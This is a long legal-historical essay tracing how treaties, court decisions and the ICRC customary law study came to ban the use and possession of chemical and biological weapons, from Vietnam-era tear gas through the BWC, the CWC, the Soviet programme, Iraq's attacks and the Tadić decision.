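American forces in Vietnam used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of cover, and herbicides to strip forests and destroy crops. Australia, a party to the Protocol, also used irritant gases there. The United States argued that the law could hardly forbid soldiers from using agents that police used on their own citizens.

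SIPRI considers this argument worthless, because domestic law governs the police and the law of war governs armies. An army can also use tear gas to force people into the line of fire, which police normally don't do. But the argument attracted some support. Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol prohibited tear gas, but in 1970 it decided that CS, the newer tear gas then used by police and armies, fell outside the ban because it was "not significantly harmful". According to SIPRI, British files show that officials in 1930 wanted to ban tear gas even though they knew it might be harmless to health.

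The Assembly addressed the dispute in Resolution 2603 A of 16 December 1969. It declared that using "any chemical agents of warfare" in international armed conflicts was contrary to the "generally recognized rules of international law, as embodied in" the Protocol. It defined these agents as substances, "whether gaseous, liquid or solid", that might be used for their direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. This definition covered tear gas and herbicides. Eighty states voted for the resolution, the United States and two others voted against, and 36 abstained.

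The vote was strong evidence of what the Protocol meant, since the United States was not a party and its objection to that reading carried no legal weight. It was weaker evidence of custom, because the United States was one of the states the rule most affected and many important states abstained. By this time the United States accepted a customary duty not to engage in "gas" or "germ" warfare but insisted that the duty did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides.

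SIPRI admits that the vote alone did not prove a customary ban on tear gas and herbicides, but concludes that their military use in Vietnam was illegal in principle. It argues that a comprehensive ban had formed before the war and that violations by a few states could not narrow it. It also notes that the United States apparently made its first formal claim that tear gas was lawful only after it had begun using the gas in Vietnam.

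However, SIPRI concedes elsewhere in the same study that before 1966 the existence of the customary rule was "perhaps not beyond discussion". If so, the United States was using tear gas and openly defending its use while the rule was still forming, and its position helped determine what the rule covered. It is safer to conclude that by the early 1970s custom prohibited biological weapons and lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, while its application to tear gas and herbicides remained in dispute.

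### The verdict on use and on stockpiles

SIPRI no longer saw room for serious dispute about that core. It said that many governments, but not all, had thought between the wars that custom prohibited these weapons, and that this conviction was universal by the time it wrote. Most international lawyers agreed that a rule existed, though George Bunn, an American writer it cites, described it more cautiously as a ban on first use.

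The same study found no general ban on preparing for chemical or biological warfare, either in the Protocol or in custom. It called the law on producing and possessing chemical weapons "rudimentary". The existing rules were mostly restrictions on particular countries, such as West Germany's 1954 renunciation of chemical and biological weapons and the limits that the 1947 peace treaties imposed on Italy and four other states.

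On 25 November 1969, President Nixon promised that the United States would never use biological weapons and would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. He also renounced possession of biological weapons. In SIPRI's view, the promises about use only restated what the law already required. The promise about possession was a policy, which a later government could reverse unless a treaty prevented it.

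One American writer had argued that the arsenals proved states did not believe in a ban on use. SIPRI replied that a state could keep such weapons for reprisals and still accept that using them first was illegal. SIPRI thus defended the ban on use by giving stockpiles a lawful purpose.

The argument for keeping weapons for reprisal was already failing for biological weapons. A reprisal must be roughly proportionate, and an epidemic could hardly be. SIPRI therefore thought the law was moving towards forbidding biological weapons even in reprisal, which would leave no legitimate reason to own them. In April 1972 many states signed a treaty against possessing biological weapons, while chemical arsenals remained lawful.

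## 1972 to 1997: treaties ban possession

In July 1969, four months before President Nixon gave up American biological weapons, Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. According to Leitenberg's written testimony for the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet Union opposed separating the two until 1971 and then negotiated the final wording with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

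### A ban without inspectors

Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) promises in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. The convention has no list of forbidden germs. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax, and so may an army testing treatments for its soldiers. A culture is illegal if its type or amount is not justified by such work, but outsiders can rarely judge whether it is.

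Article I of the BWC does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already prohibited. Article VIII leaves duties under the Protocol intact. A party can hardly use a biological weapon without having one, which Article I forbids, and in 1996 the parties confirmed that use would violate Article I.

The preamble calls on "all States to comply strictly" with the Protocol's principles, while Article I begins "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes". A preamble creates no duties, but the contrast suggests that the drafters already saw the ban on use as a matter for every state and the ban on possession as one a state had to join.

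Parties had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes, but the treaty provided for no inspections. A party that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself (Poli, 2022, *Chemical and Biological Weapons' Disarmament*). No party used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation.

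States accepted such a weak arrangement partly because they did not expect to need biological weapons. Poli explains that they saw chemical weapons as a more realistic military option because an epidemic could spread beyond anyone's control, so they insisted on strict verification only for chemical weapons.

Later attempts to strengthen the BWC mostly failed. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but by 2019, 57 of them had never submitted a report. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have provided for visits and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The BWC now has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, but it still has no inspectors. Germs are also harder to police than gas because they multiply, so even a small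 illegal stockpile can matter militarily.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC, its leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, some run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war with the United States seemed likely. Such plants can be kept ready for years without a stockpile that anyone could find.

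An accident gave outsiders their best glimpse of the programme. In spring 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and released anthrax spores over the area, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a paper from January 2026. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

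American intelligence agencies had collected evidence of the accident without noticing it. When reports of an epidemic reached the West, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

The analysts still disagreed about what the accident proved. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from about March 1980 that the department's historians later published, records that most members of an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented, agreeing that the accident pointed to biological warfare stocks but finding too little evidence that the facility was currently producing weapons. Keeping old stocks would also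 have violated the BWC, but a laboratory working on vaccines could lawfully hold some anthrax. Only someone with access to the site could have established how much anthrax was there and why.

Scientists later confirmed where the spores came from. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), published in *Science*, mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the germ's genome from the tissue of two victims and found an ordinary wild strain with no sign of genetic engineering. Neither study could have determined from the germ alone whether somebody had grown it for a weapon.

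The full programme became known through Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its major laboratories and defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials confronted the Soviet government in March 1990 and raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that he knew about it.

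In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, publicly admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological sites, but talks on carrying out the agreement failed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and he said it was unknown whether the programme had ever completely ended.

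The Soviet denials are weak evidence about customary law. By denying the programme instead of defending it, Soviet leaders accepted that it would be illegal, but a treaty already bound them. Much of the confrontation also took place in private, and other states could not support or dispute a legal protest they had not heard. No newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, says that many people outside the security community first learned of its scale that year.

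### Iraq's gas attacks

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and during the war repeatedly attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. In March 1984, specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had injured Iranian soldiers. Investigations continued until 1988. According to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, they grew into a permanent mechanism that lets UN members ask the Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks.

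The Security Council responded weakly to the investigators' findings. In March 1986 its president issued a statement that named Iraq and condemned its use of chemical weapons as a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and several of its most powerful members were supporting Iraq in the war.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with poison gas. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured the town, which is in the Kurdish part of Iraq. The gas killed several thousand people, most of them civilians, and Iraqi courts later tried officials over the attack. In May the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 612, which condemned the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War without naming Iraq as the user. The Council told both sides not to use them in future.

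The condemnations concerned Iraq's use of gas. Iraq had joined no treaty that prohibited it from making or storing gas, so governments that wanted to stop production turned to its suppliers. In 1985 some of them formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on materials for chemical weapons, and later for biological weapons. The arrangement is informal, and its members could stop supplying Iraq's factories without claiming that the factories were illegal.

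The war also made negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty more urgent, as the course chapter and Poli note. Iraq had promised not to use gas, built an arsenal lawfully and then used it. A ban on possession would at least give other states grounds to object before an attack. In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the ban on use and called for an early treaty against developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. Like the UN General Assembly in 1966, they treated possession as a matter for a future agreement.

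### Moscow accepts inspections

The Soviet Union had long resisted letting foreign inspectors into its military sites. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft treaty that included inspections at short notice, which gave the Geneva talks new momentum. But the two sides remained far apart until August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that his country would accept inspections on demand with no right to refuse them. That October the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats some of its chemical munitions at a military base in Shikhany.

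Soviet openness did not extend to biological weapons. Politburo documents described by Leitenberg show that in November 1986 officials were already discussing a plan to destroy the biological stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. No treaty gave inspectors a right to look for the programme.

On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest holders of chemical weapons, signed an agreement to stop producing them and to give up most of their stocks, keeping 5,000 tons each. They also promised, in a passage Crawford quotes, to "make every effort" to conclude a global ban. The agreement never entered into force because the multilateral treaty overtook it.

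Retaliation remained an obstacle to the treaty. The United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stocks until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand and promised that once the treaty was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. Since 1925 governments had justified their stockpiles by reserving the right to reply in kind, so in giving up that right the United States also lost the main legal argument for keeping the weapons.

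The chairman of the negotiations said that states could accept a total ban because its obligations were "absolutely non-discriminatory". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, recognises five states as nuclear powers and prohibits its other parties from making nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly commended the CWC's text without a vote in November 1992. Crawford notes that 130 states signed it within two days of its opening for signature in January 1993.

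### How the chemical convention works

Parties to the CWC promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government commentary, explains that this applies even if a non-party attacks them with gas. The convention therefore ended its parties' right to retaliate with chemical weapons, which many states had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. It also bans the use of gas in civil wars and against a government's own population, which the Protocol did not cover, according to the commentary.

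The definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose. All toxic chemicals, including any not yet invented, and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons unless a party intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts consistent with it. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics. A party may keep a tank of it for making plastics but not for filling shells.

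In 1925 the military committee in Geneva found no way to separate war materials from industrial ones. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) no longer had to sort every chemical into one category or the other, but someone still had to check what states were doing with them. The convention therefore combines the ban with a detailed system of verification.

A new party has 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. It must then give inspectors access to the stocks and may move the weapons only to a destruction facility. The convention took effect in April 1997 and required the original parties to begin destroying their weapons within two years and finish within ten. A state that joins after those ten years must destroy its weapons as soon as possible. Each party pays for destroying its own weapons and, in general, for the inspections that verify their destruction.

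Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, according to the risk they pose and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. A plant becomes subject to routine inspection if it handles more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in a year. That amount ranges from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before it inspects such a plant. Inspectors can examine records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. A visit normally lasts no more than 96 hours, and no plant receives more than two routine visits a year.

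Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any party can request one at any location in another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. According to Poli, no state had requested one by 2022. Governments preferred to settle suspicions between themselves, partly because a formal challenge could damage relations. They also disagreed about whether they had to consult the suspected state first. Poli thinks the threat of a challenge inspection still deters cheating. This is plausible but difficult to test while nobody uses the procedure.

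### What states declared and destroyed

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and 417,833 items such as munitions and containers. On 7 July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that a plant in Kentucky, United States, had destroyed the last declared munition (OPCW 2023). *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* treats this as the main success of the CWC, and it is hard to think of another arms treaty under which inspectors have watched states destroy an entire declared class of weapons.

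Destroying chemical weapons stockpiles took much longer than the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had planned. The original deadline was April 2007, and the United States finished more than sixteen years later. Albania joined in 1994 but did not acknowledge its sixteen tons of chemical agent until 2003, and it also missed the 2007 deadline.

The total also includes only what governments declared, and Syria, one of the eight, had hidden part of its programme. Even so, the CWC gave other states a declaration that inspectors could compare with what they found, which the BWC had never done. An incomplete declaration is itself a breach of the convention, and outsiders can prove it without showing that anyone has used a weapon.

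### Leaving the treaties and staying outside them

Both conventions are permanent, but each lets a party withdraw over extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. A party leaving the BWC must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. A party leaving the CWC must also notify the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty records. Under both treaties, the departing party must explain which events led it to leave, but no other state has to accept its reasons.

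Under the clause reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XVI*, leaving the CWC does not affect a state's duties under other rules of international law, particularly those under the Geneva Protocol. The drafters thus made sure that a departing state could not claim to have escaped the older ban on use, but they included no comparable provision to keep the duty to disarm in force.

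States that stay outside the CWC lose access to some of the chemical trade. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a chapter by two OPCW officials, describe different restrictions for each schedule:

| Chemicals | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Prohibited |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Prohibited since 29 April 2000 |
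| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed with a certificate of peaceful use |

The restriction on Schedule 2 chemicals affects textile makers as well as weapons programmes, because both use thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the non-party must certify who will use it and for what, and promise not to pass it on. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with encouraging states to join, but do not separate this effect from other reasons for joining.

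These restrictions legally bind only the parties that agreed to them. A German company may not sell thiodiglycol to Egypt, because Germany has accepted a duty to prevent the sale. Egypt, which has not joined the CWC, breaks no duty under it by making the chemical itself, even if it intends to turn the chemical into mustard gas.

Delegates in 1925 had rejected an export ban partly because countries with chemical industries could have kept arming themselves while denying supplies to everyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) avoids this problem by requiring the exporters to disarm too. A state that loses access to trade restricted by the convention can regain it by accepting the same obligations.

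### What custom cannot supply

Customary law could in principle prohibit every state from possessing chemical weapons, but it could not set the CWC's deadlines and inspection thresholds or create an organisation to employ the inspectors. States had to negotiate and consent to these. In return, governments that gave up their stockpiles gained the right to have inspectors check whether their rivals were doing the same.

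If customary law bound a non-party to the ban on possession but not to the rest of the CWC, that state would have to disarm without gaining the right to inspect others, and its neighbours would have no right to inspect it. A government could therefore support the CWC and still deny that custom already required it to disarm.

This argument is weaker for biological weapons. The BWC shows that states can agree to ban possession without inspections, at least when they see little military value in the weapons, and a customary ban would not need inspections either. The Soviet programme shows that such a ban provides little assurance, but a rule can bind states even when nobody can verify that they obey it.

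## 1995 to 2005: courts and the Red Cross declare the use ban customary

The Geneva Protocol prohibits gas "in war", and it was unclear whether that included civil wars. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled that question for its parties, but for other states the answer depended on customary law. In 1995, in a case that did not involve gas, an international court decided that customary law also prohibited using gas in civil wars.

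### The Tadić decision

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try crimes from the wars there. It first tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of killing and abusing prisoners. Tadić argued that the tribunal could try violations of the laws of war only if they took place in a war between states. On 2 October 1995 the Appeals Chamber rejected this argument and held that customary law also regulates civil wars, including which weapons the sides may use.

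The judges argued partly from principle, calling it "preposterous" that a government should be allowed to put down a rebellion with weapons it may not use against another state. They then used chemical weapons as an example and reviewed what governments had said in 1988 about Iraq's gas attacks on its Kurdish population.

On 7 September 1988 the twelve members of the European Community condemned any use of chemical weapons and called for respect for international humanitarian law (the law of war). Britain called the attack on Halabja a "serious and grave violation" of that law and of the Geneva Protocol. The West German parliament rejected the view that the Protocol allowed a government to use gas on its own territory by not expressly forbidding it.

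The United States made the clearest legal claim. In guidance for its press officers, the State Department acknowledged the doubt about the words "in war" but said that using gas against civilians would still violate "the customary international law that is applicable to internal armed conflicts".

Iraq denied the attacks and reaffirmed that it would respect international law. Its foreign minister confirmed to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that this meant renouncing chemical weapons inside Iraq as well as against foreign enemies. Turkey, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and several other governments in the region rejected the American accusations, but no government claimed that Iraq had a right to gas the Kurds. The judges concluded that a "general consensus" had "undisputedly emerged" that the ban also applied in internal conflicts.

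The judges thought that only some of the rules of international wars had passed into civil wars, and of those only the "general essence", without the detail. A flat ban on using gas loses little when the detail is dropped. The judges also held that individuals could be tried under customary law for breaking certain fundamental rules about methods of combat in a civil war, but they did not say whether the ban on gas was one of those rules.

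### How much Iraq's attacks on the Kurds prove

The evidence is weaker than the word "undisputedly" suggests. The judges quoted only Western governments as condemning Iraq, and two of them, Britain and West Germany, had already done so as members of the European Community. The judges also relied on reactions to one government's conduct within a single year.

Halabja is an awkward example of an internal conflict, since Iranian troops had just helped capture the town when Iraq attacked it. The statements of September 1988 are better evidence because Iraq and Iran had stopped fighting by then. But the American guidance mentioned only attacks on civilians, which left open whether Iraq could lawfully have gassed Kurdish fighters.

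The judges also did not discuss the earlier reported gas attacks in Yemen's civil war, though they mentioned the war as one in which both sides had agreed to respect the essential rules of the Geneva Conventions. The United States had called the use of lethal gas in Yemen contrary to international law, which supports the judges' view, but most other governments did not react, which gives it no support.

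The conclusion holds because of Iraq's own behaviour. A government fighting a rebellion had a strong motive to claim that the ban did not apply inside its borders, but Iraq denied the attacks and accepted that it did. Its Arab neighbours defended it without making that legal argument either. The reasoning in *Nicaragua* suggests that such denials support a rule.

The judges could also have used stronger evidence. In January 1993, 130 states signed a convention that prohibits using chemical weapons "under any circumstances", but the passage on gas does not mention it. Although signing does not prove that a state believes it has a customary duty, the signatures would have shown support well beyond Europe and North America.

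Colombia's Constitutional Court had reached the same conclusion in May 1995. According to *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors*, a chapter on the law governing armed groups, the Colombian judges relied on a 1990 declaration that the ban applies to internal conflicts. The Yugoslavia tribunal likewise cited a declaration by private experts for the broader principle that weapons unlawful in international wars are also unlawful in internal ones. Such experts can summarise what states do and believe, but they cannot create custom.

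*Approaching Custom Identification as a Conflict Avoidance Technique* (2018) criticizes this looseness. It presents the Tadić decision as an example of how courts struggle to stay faithful to practice and *opinio juris*, and argues that the judges introduced a new model for identifying custom. Later events have made the judges' conclusion easier to defend, at least for gas. Chemical attacks in Syria's civil war drew condemnation that *Crossing the red line* (2019) describes as universal. In 1995 the judges were probably right about where the law was heading but too confident about how far it had already moved.

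### The Red Cross study

*From treaty to custom* recounts that until 1977 states normally made the law of war at diplomatic conferences. But many states had not joined the two 1977 protocols that supplement the Geneva Conventions, and existing treaties contained few rules on civil wars. According to Henckaerts in *Assessing the Laws and Customs of War*, the protocol on civil wars has only 15 substantive articles, while the one on international wars has more than 80.

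In January 1995 a group of government experts proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on which customary rules applied in international and non-international armed conflicts. That December, an international conference of Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and states party to the Geneva Conventions endorsed the proposal, so the ICRC could say that governments had asked for the report.

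The study took nearly ten years. Researchers in almost fifty countries reported on their own governments' practice, and the ICRC searched its archives on nearly forty conflicts. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, an ICRC lawyer, and Louise Doswald-Beck published the results in 2005, with 161 rules in one volume and the supporting practice in another. In *Twenty years on*, an ICRC review of the project, Maritano (2025) counts 135 rules that apply in both international and civil wars. Eight more apply in international wars but only "arguably" in civil wars, because the evidence for civil wars was less extensive.

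Five of the rules concern poison and chemical or biological weapons. None of them is among the eight doubtful ones.

| Rule | What it prohibits |
|---|---|
| 72 | Using poison or poisoned weapons |
| 73 | Using biological weapons |
| 74 | Using chemical weapons |
| 75 | Using riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare |
| 76 | Using herbicides as a method of warfare in certain circumstances, for example if they amount to chemical weapons or would do excessive harm to civilians |

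Rule 72 restates the Hague rule on poison. Rules 75 and 76 deal with the dispute over tear gas and herbicides left over from the Vietnam War. The ICRC adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording on tear gas, which bans it as a method of warfare but lets police use it. It was more cautious about herbicides and did not propose a complete ban.

### The evidence for Rules 73 and 74

One obstacle to a general ban on biological weapons was that 37 states had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving a right to retaliate. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)* (2012), the online edition of the study's chapter, 17 of these states had withdrawn the reservation. Another 18 had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so they could not lawfully possess the weapons they would need to retaliate. The other two, Angola and Israel, had reserved only a right to respond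 to someone else's violation.

Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck again use disarmament as evidence when they argue that the ban on using biological weapons covers civil wars. They infer from three decades of efforts to eliminate biological weapons that states believe these weapons "should not exist and therefore must not be used in any circumstances".

If states believed that international law required biological weapons not to exist, custom would prohibit possession as well as use, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck do not propose a rule against possession. "Should not exist" could describe a political aim as easily as a legal duty, and most states that gave up the weapons were carrying out a treaty. A ban on use is easier to infer, because a government that wants to abolish a weapon everywhere is unlikely to think it may use that weapon on its own rebels.

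For Rule 74, the study relies on the treaties from 1899 onwards, military manuals, national laws and the condemnation of confirmed chemical attacks. For civil wars it also cites the Tadić decision, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the ICRC's appeals to warring parties as a factor in the growth of custom in such wars. Henckaerts later quoted that passage to defend counting ICRC statements as practice, which is somewhat circular. But the tribunal's finding on gas did not depend on any ICRC appeal, so the circularity does not undermine Rule 74 itself.

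All five rules are about use because governments had asked the ICRC to identify the customary law that applies in armed conflicts. A state can stockpile weapons in peacetime, and SIPRI had already placed bans on possession outside the law of war. Since nobody had asked the ICRC whether custom also prohibited possession, the absence of such a rule from its list is not evidence that custom contains none.

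### The American objections

The United States was the first government to comment formally on the study. In November 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wrote to the ICRC's president. Bellinger and Haynes (2007), in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, accept that many of the rules are binding law but doubt that the ICRC has proved it. Henckaerts (2007) replied in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* as a co-author of the study, not on behalf of the ICRC.

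Bellinger and Haynes thought the study gave too much weight to written material and too little to what armies do in operations. They pointed out that a military manual may just repeat a state's treaty duties or give instructions for policy reasons. A government may also vote for a UN resolution without believing it states the law.

Henckaerts answered that the study had examined operations, including American targeting in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War, but that a description of an attack does not show whether it was lawful. Armies bomb military bases and sometimes homes, and only the reactions of governments show that bombing homes is a violation and not a precedent. He also argued that one manual can represent many instances of practice, since it sets out what soldiers should do every day. The researchers had also checked how states voted on UN resolutions and had never treated one as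 decisive.

Bellinger and Haynes found that many rules lacked enough state practice to meet the "extensive and virtually uniform" standard from the *North Sea* case. Henckaerts replied that the amount of practice needed depends on the subject. Nobody doubts the rule about the white flag of truce, even though armies rarely discuss it and discuss targeting constantly. He added that a weapons ban gains support whenever armies refrain from using the banned weapon, which happens in every conflict and is almost impossible to count.

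The last argument overstates the support for the study, because only deliberate restraint counts as evidence of a customary rule, and most armies that don't use gas don't have any. The written evidence that Bellinger and Haynes distrusted is therefore indispensable for showing that the ban on using chemical weapons is customary.

They also accused the study of merging practice with *opinio juris*. Its introduction had said that where practice is dense enough, *opinio juris* does not usually need to be proved separately. Henckaerts insisted that the ICRC had analysed *opinio juris* for each rule, but the commentaries usually omit that analysis. Readers therefore have to take his claim partly on trust, which is unsatisfactory in a work meant to show its evidence.

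Bellinger and Haynes also complained that the ICRC gave too little weight to contrary practice, especially by states outside the relevant treaties. Henckaerts replied that the researchers had used lists of non-parties for each treaty, and had declined to call several provisions of the 1977 protocol customary because non-parties acted otherwise. The Americans also objected to the use of statements by non-governmental organisations. Henckaerts said that these had carried no weight, and that the ICRC's own statements had only reinforced conclusions that state practice already supported.

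Bellinger and Haynes also saw little evidence that many rules had become binding in civil wars. Henckaerts thought they were mistaking violations of a rule for the absence of one, and that their approach would let the worst offenders decide what the law was. He pointed out that every treaty on the law of war since 1996 had also covered civil wars. He also said the ICRC had never cited American manuals as evidence of rules for civil wars, because the United States applied the manuals there only as a matter of policy.

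Very little of this criticism weakens Rule 74. Bellinger and Haynes examined four rules in detail, on aid workers, environmental damage, exploding bullets and the right of national courts to try foreign war criminals. They did not challenge any of the rules on poison, chemical or biological weapons. In 1967 the United States had itself accepted a customary ban on using gas, and in 1988 it applied one to attacks on civilians in a civil war.

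One of their warnings, which matters more for possession, was that a treaty's rules would not necessarily be custom even if every state joined, because states might have joined precisely because they thought no rule existed without it. Anyone using the number of parties to the CWC to prove a customary ban on possession would have to answer that objection.

### Whose practice counts most

The sharpest disagreement was over specially affected states, whose practice the *North Sea* judgment had said must be included. Bellinger and Haynes wanted the term to mean states with a distinctive history of fighting wars. In the American view, the study wrongly gave the practice of these states, which have tested their doctrine in combat, the same weight as that of states with little experience of war.

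Henckaerts accepted that some states contribute more practice than others but doubted that their practice should count for more. The Court had been dealing with the law of the sea, where only some countries have a coast. But any country can find itself at war, so all have an interest in the rules of war.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* (2025), written for a workshop on the study's twentieth anniversary, proposes a compromise that would give extra weight to states that have long experience of the subject, state their legal views openly and are not alone in holding them, but would give no single state a veto. Under this test, a customary ban on reprisals against civilians remains contested, because the United States and Britain have publicly declined to accept an absolute one.

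The ban on using chemical weapons passes the same test. The countries with the most relevant experience include the United States and Russia, which had the largest arsenals, and Iran, whose soldiers suffered repeated gas attacks. All three have joined a convention that bans use in any circumstances. Iraq, the worst recent offender, denied its attacks on the Kurds and did not claim a right to carry them out. The result is the same whether one counts all states equally or gives more weight to military powers.

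The choice of method would matter more for possession. Only four UN members remain outside the CWC, so a headcount would give them little weight. But if one of them keeps chemical weapons as a deterrent, a ban on possession would affect it far more than the many states that never wanted such weapons.

### From a disputed study to a standard reference

Lawyers kept relying on the study despite the criticism. *Assessing the authority of the ICRC customary IHL study* (Milanovic and Sivakumaran, 2022) reports that Google Scholar listed 1,876 citations of the ICRC study by July 2021, about twice as many as for a leading commentary on the 1977 protocols. The paper also examines how governments, courts and other influential bodies cite the study, and finds that they increasingly accept a rule as customary simply because the study lists it.

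Courts have long relied on earlier judgments to establish that a rule is customary. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice declared that basic protections in the Geneva Conventions were customary, without setting out the practice behind them. The Yugoslavia tribunal cited that judgment, the Rwanda tribunal cited the Yugoslavia tribunal, and the court for Sierra Leone cited both. Milanovic and Sivakumaran do not object in principle, since it would be wasteful for every court to start again. But a long list of judgments may contain very little independent research.

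They do not claim that every state accepts the study. Its authority has grown because it is useful and governments have not sustained organised opposition to it. The United States and some other governments praised the study's collection of evidence but criticised its conclusions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The United States' Practical Approach to Identifying Customary Law of Armed Conflict*.

In the review, Maritano also acknowledges continuing criticism of the method, but considers the study's main achievement to be showing how custom fills gaps in the treaties. Since 2007 the ICRC and the British Red Cross have been adding new practice to what is now an online database, but they have left the 161 rules of 2005 unchanged.

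A judge or government lawyer can now cite Rule 74 to show that custom bans the use of chemical weapons. A lawyer who thinks custom also bans stockpiling them has no equivalent rule to cite and must assemble the evidence from the beginning. The use ban may therefore seem more settled than the stockpiling ban partly because of the ICRC's mandate, and not only because of what states do and believe.

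### Use outside armed conflict

The ICRC considers Rule 74 binding on armed groups as well as on all states, according to its short guide to the treaty, *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*. But like the rest of the study, the rule applies only in armed conflict. Fighting between a government and an armed group counts as armed conflict only if the violence is intense enough and the group is sufficiently organised. A terrorist attack with nerve gas in a country at peace would not normally qualify.

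Fortin (2016), in *Prohibition prescrite au sous-paragraphe B de l'article premier de la Convention*, argues that a customary ban on use now exists outside armed conflict too. She cites Colombia and Chechnya, where it was far from obvious whether the fighting was an armed conflict or a counter-terrorist operation. Governments often prefer not to admit they are in a civil war, and a ban that applied at all times would make the classification matter less.

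She begins with the CWC clause that forbids parties ever to use chemical weapons. Applying the *North Sea* conditions, she finds that the clause could serve as a general rule and that enough practice and legal belief followed its adoption to create a parallel custom. The custom would bind states outside the convention and any state that withdrew from it. In countries where treaties take effect only through legislation, judges might be able to apply the custom directly. Some scholars think it could also bind armed groups.

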